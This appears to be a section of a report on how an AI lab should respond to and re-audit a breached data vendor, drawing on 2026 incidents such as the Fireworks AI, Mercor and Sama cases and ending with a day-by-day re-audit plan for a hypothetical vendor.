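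### The first days

The lab should cut the vendor's access first and investigate afterwards. Uber disconnected immediately when Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, reported a breach on 9 October 2026. It took until 13 October to establish that the hackers had reached Uber drivers' data, according to Gil, in *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup*.

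Replacing credentials takes more care. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) gives a security firm's advice to users of OpenCode, a programming tool whose makers may have exposed customers' keys in October. The firm says users should list every key the service ever stored, create replacements, revoke the old keys, and test that they no longer work. Creating the replacements first keeps a company's products running. Lab C has no live product that depends on Tarnholm's key to its snapshot, so it can revoke that key at once and decide later whether to issue another.

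A vendor's keys may expose other credentials. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how an attacker used that key to open the store and found credentials that nobody had removed from the records. The attacker used them to tamper with an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Cursor's marketplace served the tampered copy for about 11 hours on 29 October. Lab C should therefore search everything Tarnholm's keys could open, including transcripts and chat, for other credentials.

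Watching the bill for a sudden jump detects a stolen key too late. In one of Wiz's cases, attackers used a stolen key for only 14 to 120 calls a day at first, presumably to check that it still worked. Then, starting on the fourth day, they made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. If the key gives access to an unreleased model, even those first test calls could be a serious loss.

The lab must next find out which projects and people the breach exposed. It can mark each row in its inventory of what the vendor holds as exposed, not exposed or unknown. It should treat "unknown" as exposed, because a vendor's first account often understates the breach. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that Fireworks at first had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' datasets. Fireworks said in its 9 November update that the breach had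 affected datasets and unfinished models for a limited set of accounts.

Notion, a workplace software company, had a similar experience. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) reports that Notion learned of the breach on the evening of 2 November and at first believed it involved only synthetic test data. Fireworks warned of real customer records on 6 November, and Notion had a confirmed list on 8 November. The records included whatever users had typed to Notion's AI, which could contain passwords.

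"No evidence of access" is reassuring only if the vendor's logs would have recorded the access. A lab should ask which logs exist, which dates they cover, and whether the intruder could have altered them.

By the morning of 3 November, Notion had disconnected Fireworks and deleted all its files there. Deletion prevents further copying, but it can also destroy evidence. Before deleting anything, a lab in the same position should save the access logs and a list of the files with their hashes, which takes minutes if someone has already written the script.

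The lab itself may need to notify some of the people affected. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company responsible for personal data generally has 72 hours after it becomes aware of a breach to notify the regulator. Among Tarnholm's clients, this would matter most to Lab B, whose users' conversations are stored on Tarnholm's platform.

The lab then has to decide whether to pause work, as Meta did after the Mercor breach, though OpenAI did not. Ideally, it decides separately for each project. Lab A's contractors could probably carry on with new passwords, because they work on Lab A's platform. Lab C should stop all tests on its snapshot. Neither lab should send new rubrics through Tarnholm's chat until someone has found out who else can read it.

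Pausing work after a breach costs contractors income and gives vendors a reason to delay reporting it. A lab can reduce both problems by agreeing in advance to a short pause, with some pay for contractors, if the vendor reports quickly. If Lab C paid 40 contractors $50 an hour for 20 hours a week during a two-week pause, it would spend $80,000, or 1.6% of a $5 million order.

### Evidence for restarting work

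Before it restores access, Lab C should have:

- a forensic report that explains how the intruder got in, with the dates of the first and last known access;
- test results confirming that Tarnholm has closed that route and that the old credentials fail;
- a list of affected projects and people, with any gaps in the logs marked;
- a match between Tarnholm's tasks and graders and the hashes Lab C saved before the breach.

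An outside investigator should write the report. In the United States, companies often hire the investigator through their lawyers, which can help keep the findings out of court. They may then refuse to share the full report, but Lab C can ask the investigator to sign a separate statement of facts.

Before reconnecting to a breached vendor, a customer most needs to know how the attacker got in. Fireworks brought in Unit 42, the investigations team at Palo Alto Networks, but by mid-November Fireworks had not said how anyone first obtained its internal credentials. On 24 October, 18 days after Fireworks discovered the first intrusion, an attacker reached its development machines through a cloud provider that hosted them. A customer that had reconnected after two weeks without incident would have been connected when the second intrusion happened.

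Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* (2026) lists the fixes Fireworks reported, including new credentials, fewer privileged accounts and better logging. These are sensible, and a lab could test each of them. But until the vendor can explain the original theft, the lab can't be sure the fixes address what caused it.

Comparing hashes can't show whether anyone tampered with tasks that contractors created during the intrusion, because there is no earlier copy to compare them with. Lab C can discard those tasks or pay a second expert to check them.

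### What customers have changed since April 2026

Little is public about how labs have changed their contracts with data vendors, or their audits of them, since the Mercor breach. The best-documented changes are to which vendors they use. Meta ended its work with Mercor after a security review. It also ended its contract with Sama, a San Francisco company whose staff in Nairobi labelled data for Meta's AI systems, and said Sama did not meet its standards, according to LiFO's *Εταιρεία στην Κένυα που συνεργάζεται με τη Meta απολύει πάνω από 1.000*, a Greek report based on the Guardian's reporting.

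The Sama decision followed press reports about private footage from Meta's smart glasses, and no hacker was involved. It is therefore poor evidence of how Meta responds to weak access controls.

In November 2025, before the Mercor breach, an intruder stole data about OpenAI's developer customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company. ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* reports that OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services, stopped using it and promised a wider review of its suppliers. OpenAI also said that it holds vendors "accountable for the highest bar for security and privacy", but that statement doesn't specify which tests a vendor has to pass.

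OpenRouter, a company outside the labs, has described its changes in more detail. It passes customers' requests to a pool of providers that run AI models. In November 2026 it removed three providers after the security firm Dragos found data leaking from the pool. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that OpenRouter also withdrew the label "Zero Data Retention" from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer their models. The label is a promise that nobody stores the customer's prompt.

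ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* reports that OpenRouter will now permanently run the kind of test Dragos used, and that an endpoint must pass validation before it regains the label. It names the removed providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita. These may not be the same three providers in which Dragos reported intruders, because Novita described its own problem as a routing mistake.

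Commentators have mostly offered advice. David recommends limiting what each vendor's key can access and where it can be used from, sending vendors as little data as possible, and practising how to cut off a vendor. Labs have good reason to do all of this, but outsiders can't tell how many do.

### Software and fourth parties

A software bill of materials lists every package in a system, with its version. It would have helped on 24 March, when Mercor needed to know which of its machines had installed LiteLLM that day. Lab C can rehearse this by naming a package without warning and giving Tarnholm four hours to list the machines that run it. The reviewer then picks three machines and checks what is installed on them. A list compiled once a year would probably fail this test within weeks of being compiled.

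A supplier list can be wrong even if nobody lied. Novita mistakenly sent some customers' requests to another company's servers for 167 days, from 28 May to 11 November. Dragos also found a routing service that forwarded part of its traffic to a marketplace without telling customers.

Lab C should compare Tarnholm's supplier list with a month of outgoing connections from the servers that hold its material. Tarnholm has to explain every address that doesn't belong to a listed supplier. This check won't reveal a manager who pastes a rubric into a chatbot at home.

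Approving suppliers also has limits. Fireworks' customers would probably have approved the cloud provider that hosted its development machines, since renting servers is normal. Banning customer data from those machines might have protected customers better.

### Separation between clients

Zeabur, a hosting company for software developers, suffered an intrusion of the kind a separation test should catch. On 27 August 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in one user's public service and crossed four boundaries between systems to reach Zeabur's production environment, where part of the database held other users' passwords and keys. In Zeabur's account of the incident, Lin (2026) admits to gaps in how the company stored its internal credentials and limited their permissions.

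Tarnholm can't let Lab C's testers search Lab A's files, but it can create a dummy client on the same systems and give it 20 planted files. The testers first try to reach those files from an ordinary contractor's account on Lab C's project. They then try again from one of Tarnholm's servers, because an intruder who gets that far may find internal credentials there.

Tarnholm might protect the dummy client better than its real ones. To rule this out, an independent tester can compare the dummy's permission settings with those of Labs A and B, without opening either lab's files.

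### Retention limits

For identity papers and recordings, a count is better evidence of deletion than a sample. If a reviewer looked for the recordings of 60 rejected applicants and found none, almost 1,900 of the 38,000 could still be stored. A query that counts every file older than the limit covers the whole store and takes about as long as checking the sample. Tarnholm should also show that it has deleted old backups, and get the same confirmation from its identity-checking firm.

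A lawsuit may require Tarnholm to keep records it would otherwise delete. Tarnholm should move those records to a separate store that only two or three named people can open, and note which case requires them.

The same limits should apply to routine logs. Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential on GitHub and that an outsider used it to download stored prompts from June and July. If Together AI had deleted prompts after a week, the outsider would have found far fewer.

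### Workspaces hosted by the lab

A lab that hosts the work can stop it without the vendor's help. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026), a former Sama worker recalls that Meta emptied the work queues around midnight on the day press reports about its glasses appeared. She also says Meta ran its own tracking system alongside the one Sama used.

But Uber had also built the cloud environment from which it lost its data. The attacker logged in with Fireworks' valid credentials and read driver's licence records without setting off Uber's alerts. Инк, a Russian business publication, reports that Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers.

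After a vendor breach, the lab should require a test in which someone tries to log in with a working contractor account from a network that isn't on the approved list. The login should fail. The lab should run a second test from an approved network, in which the account opens far more files than one person could read. That activity should prompt somebody at the lab to call the vendor within the hour.

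Hosting also doesn't limit what the lab shows people. Workers at Sama reportedly had to watch footage of bathroom visits and bank cards (HapaKenya, *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals*, 2026). Kenya's data protection office confirmed in March that it was investigating. A lab has to remove such material before it reaches the workspace.

### Checks between annual audits

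If an intrusion begins at a random point in the year, the next annual audit is six months away on average. Monthly checks reduce that average to about two weeks, but this helps only if the checks can detect the intrusion.

Dragos's test ran continuously. Between July and November, its researchers sent about two million prompts through AI services, each containing a web link or a credential that appeared nowhere else. If anyone opened a link or tried a credential, Dragos knew which prompt had leaked and which provider had received it. The earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew about it until the researchers told them.

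Lab C could adapt the method cheaply by planting one fake cloud key in Tarnholm's project folder, a second in its chat and a third in its code store. Since the keys open nothing, anyone who tries one has either stolen it or gone looking where they shouldn't. Tarnholm's management should agree to the practice in the contract without knowing where the keys are.

The absence of an alarm proves much less, because a rival who only wants to read rubrics has no reason to try a cloud key, and a careful thief might wait before using one. In Wiz's second case, heavy use of the stolen key did not begin until the seventh day.

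Lab C should also run its own penetration tests, starting from a single stolen account. Tarnholm's testers may be just as skilled, but Tarnholm decides what they may attack and which findings to pass on. The lab's tests should measure how long Tarnholm takes to notice the intrusion. In both of Wiz's cases, thieves tried the stolen keys within half an hour, so an alarm within an hour is a fairly generous standard. The lab needs written permission beforehand from Tarnholm and from any cloud company whose rules require it.

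### Clauses that make the changes enforceable

A vendor can refuse most of these checks unless it has agreed to them in writing. When a vendor processes personal data on a client's behalf, the GDPR requires their contract to allow audits, control the use of subcontractors, and make the vendor delete or return the data when the work ends. Those rules could cover the conversations of Lab B's European users, but they don't cover rubrics or graders. A vendor that collects passports for its own hiring is probably responsible for them in its own right. The lab therefore has to negotiate its rights over the rubrics, graders, and passports.

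The wording in this table is illustrative, and a lawyer would need to adapt it.

| Clause | Hard to enforce | Possible to test |
|---|---|---|
| Breach notice | "Promptly after confirming a breach" | Within 24 hours of suspecting misuse of any credential that can reach the lab's material |
| Audit rights | "Reasonable cooperation" | One audit a year, and another within five working days of a breach, with access to logs and the right to run penetration tests |
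| Subcontractors | "Vendor may use suppliers" | A named list, 30 days' notice of additions, a right to refuse, and the same duties in each supplier's contract |
| Deletion and return | "On request" | Return and deletion within 30 days of a project's end, backups within 90, and a signed count of the files |
| Liability | "Up to the fees paid" | A separate, higher limit for leaked material, and an insurance certificate every year |

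Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials on 6 October, somebody used them to read Uber's data on 7 October, and Uber heard on 9 October. Under a contract clause requiring notice within three days, Uber would have heard at about the same time, two days after the theft. With a 24-hour clause, Uber might have disconnected before the theft, depending on the hour.

The event that triggers a vendor's duty to report matters as much as the deadline. On 6 October, Fireworks may not have known that Uber's connection was at risk, in which case a duty to report confirmed losses would not yet have applied. Some early warnings will be false alarms, but changing keys unnecessarily does a lab much less harm than a leaked dataset.

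A vendor can fairly refuse an unrestricted audit if its logs contain other clients' names. An independent examiner can instead read the full logs and give each lab only the part that concerns it. The contract should also require the vendor to keep logs for at least a year, or there may be nothing to examine.

A lab can recover only what the vendor and its insurer can pay. Suppose Tarnholm has $2 million in the bank and $3 million in insurance. If each of its three labs claims $5 million and its contractors together claim $2 million, there is $5 million to cover $17 million in claims. If every claim is paid in the same proportion, Lab C would recover about $1.5 million. The insurance still helps, partly because an insurer may require better controls before it offers cover.

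### When the vendor closes

Sama's closure tests a deletion clause more severely than a breach would, because there may soon be nobody left to delete the data. Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi on 16 April 2026 after Meta gave notice, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026). Less than seven months later, Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported on a letter to creditors about the company winding down and selling its assets.

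It isn't publicly clear what will happen to the data Sama held. Sama may have kept little of Meta's material from work that ran on Meta's systems. But the worker who spoke to Arends described a biometric check-in at the start of every shift. Sama or a supplier may still have the biometric records, and Sama's clients would have no obvious right to demand their deletion.

A liquidator has to raise money for creditors, and data can be an asset to sell. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes a deal in which a chatbot company's buyer needs a court order to receive users' conversations without asking for their consent again. Character.ai isn't a data vendor, but a buyer might want a bankrupt vendor's rubrics and interview recordings for similar reasons. If the vendor's cloud bills go unpaid, the hosting company might also shut down the servers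 before anybody has retrieved the provenance records.

A contract should therefore state that the lab owns its material and the vendor merely holds it. It should also bring the deletion date forward if the vendor loses a major client, starts mass redundancies or misses payroll. After Sama's April announcement, its other clients had months to act while some staff who knew the systems still worked there.

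Encryption gives the lab protection that doesn't depend on the vendor's staff or on a court. Lab C can require Tarnholm to store Lab C's files encrypted, while Lab C keeps the key on its own systems. If Tarnholm closes, Lab C destroys the key, and whoever buys the disks can't read the files. Encryption doesn't protect information in screenshots, downloaded copies or contractors' notes.

### Costs, and who bears them

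These checks take up a larger share of a small vendor's staff time. If each client's audit takes 25 staff days a year, an environment start-up with three clients spends 75 days on audits, about a third of one engineer's working year. A large marketplace can hire a team to handle them.

Labs also have to find the staff. At 20 staff days per vendor, a lab with 25 vendors needs 500 days a year, or more than two full-time people. Keeping only five vendors would cut that to 100 days, but each breach would then expose more of the lab's material. Large suppliers such as Fireworks, which had more than 10,000 customers, also attract attackers who want many victims at once.

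A better way to save time is to base the length of each audit on how sensitive the vendor's material is. The lab might spend 20 days on each of the five vendors with the most sensitive material and three days on each of the other 20, or 160 days in total. It can move a vendor into the three-day group by hosting the work itself or sending the vendor less.

Labs could also share the results of a single audit, which would help small vendors most. However, the auditor would then hold a list of weaknesses in many labs' vendors, and every lab relying on the audit would be exposed to any weakness the auditor missed. A lab that joins a shared audit should apply its vendor checks to the auditor too.

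Vendors might invest more in security if they reliably lost business after breaches, but the evidence that they do is weak. Fireworks was worth $17.5 billion in July 2026. After both intrusions, it was in talks at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Mercor's valuation doubled after its breach. Growing demand for AI services may have outweighed the damage in both cases, and Fireworks' talks may not lead to a deal. Zeabur, however, is closing because of its breach.

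Individual customers sometimes leave. Notion stopped using models on Fireworks' servers, and OpenRouter could drop three providers quickly because it had others to handle the traffic. A lab that gets all its physicians from one marketplace can't credibly threaten to leave. It needs a second vendor that has already passed an audit, even if it sends that vendor little work.

### A re-audit plan for Tarnholm

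In this example, Tarnholm tells Lab C that someone has misused an engineer's credentials. Days are working days counted from that report, and the last column gives Lab C's effort in staff days.

| Days | Task | Owner | Pass condition | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Save logs; revoke every key and account Tarnholm uses at Lab C | Lab C's security lead | Every old credential fails when tested | 1 |
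| 1–3 | Mark each inventory row exposed, not exposed or unknown | Tarnholm's head of engineering; Lab C's vendor manager checks | No blank rows; logs support every "not exposed" | 2 |
| 2–5 | Compare tasks and graders with saved hashes | Lab C's data engineer | All match; work created during the intrusion set aside | 2 |
| 3–15 | Investigate the breach | Outside investigator | Report gives the route in, the dates and any gaps in the logs | 1 |
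| 10–12 | Run the software drill; explain outgoing connections | Tarnholm's head of engineering; Lab C's security engineer checks | Answer within four hours; no unexplained address | 2 |
| 12–15 | Test separation with a dummy client | Independent tester; Lab C's security engineer observes | Tester reaches none of the 20 planted files | 3 |
| 14–16 | Count files past their retention limit | Tarnholm's privacy lead; Lab C's vendor manager checks | None outside the store for court cases | 1 |
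| 16–20 | Attack from one ordinary account | Lab C's penetration testers | Tarnholm raises the alarm within an hour; no client file leaves | 5 |
| 21 | Decide whether to restart | Lab C's chief security officer | All earlier conditions met; planted keys unused for two weeks | 1 |
| 90 | Repeat the drill and the separation test without warning | Lab C's security engineer | Same results as before | 2 |

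Lab C's researchers should explain how a delay would affect their work, but they shouldn't make the decision on day 21, since they want the tasks. If the investigator still can't say how the intruder got in, Lab C could let contractors resume work in its own hosted workspace, using only public models. Tarnholm would get its snapshot key back once it explained the intrusion and passed the remaining tests. If Tarnholm fails the separation test a second time, Lab C should end the contract and start the 30-day period for returning and deleting its files.
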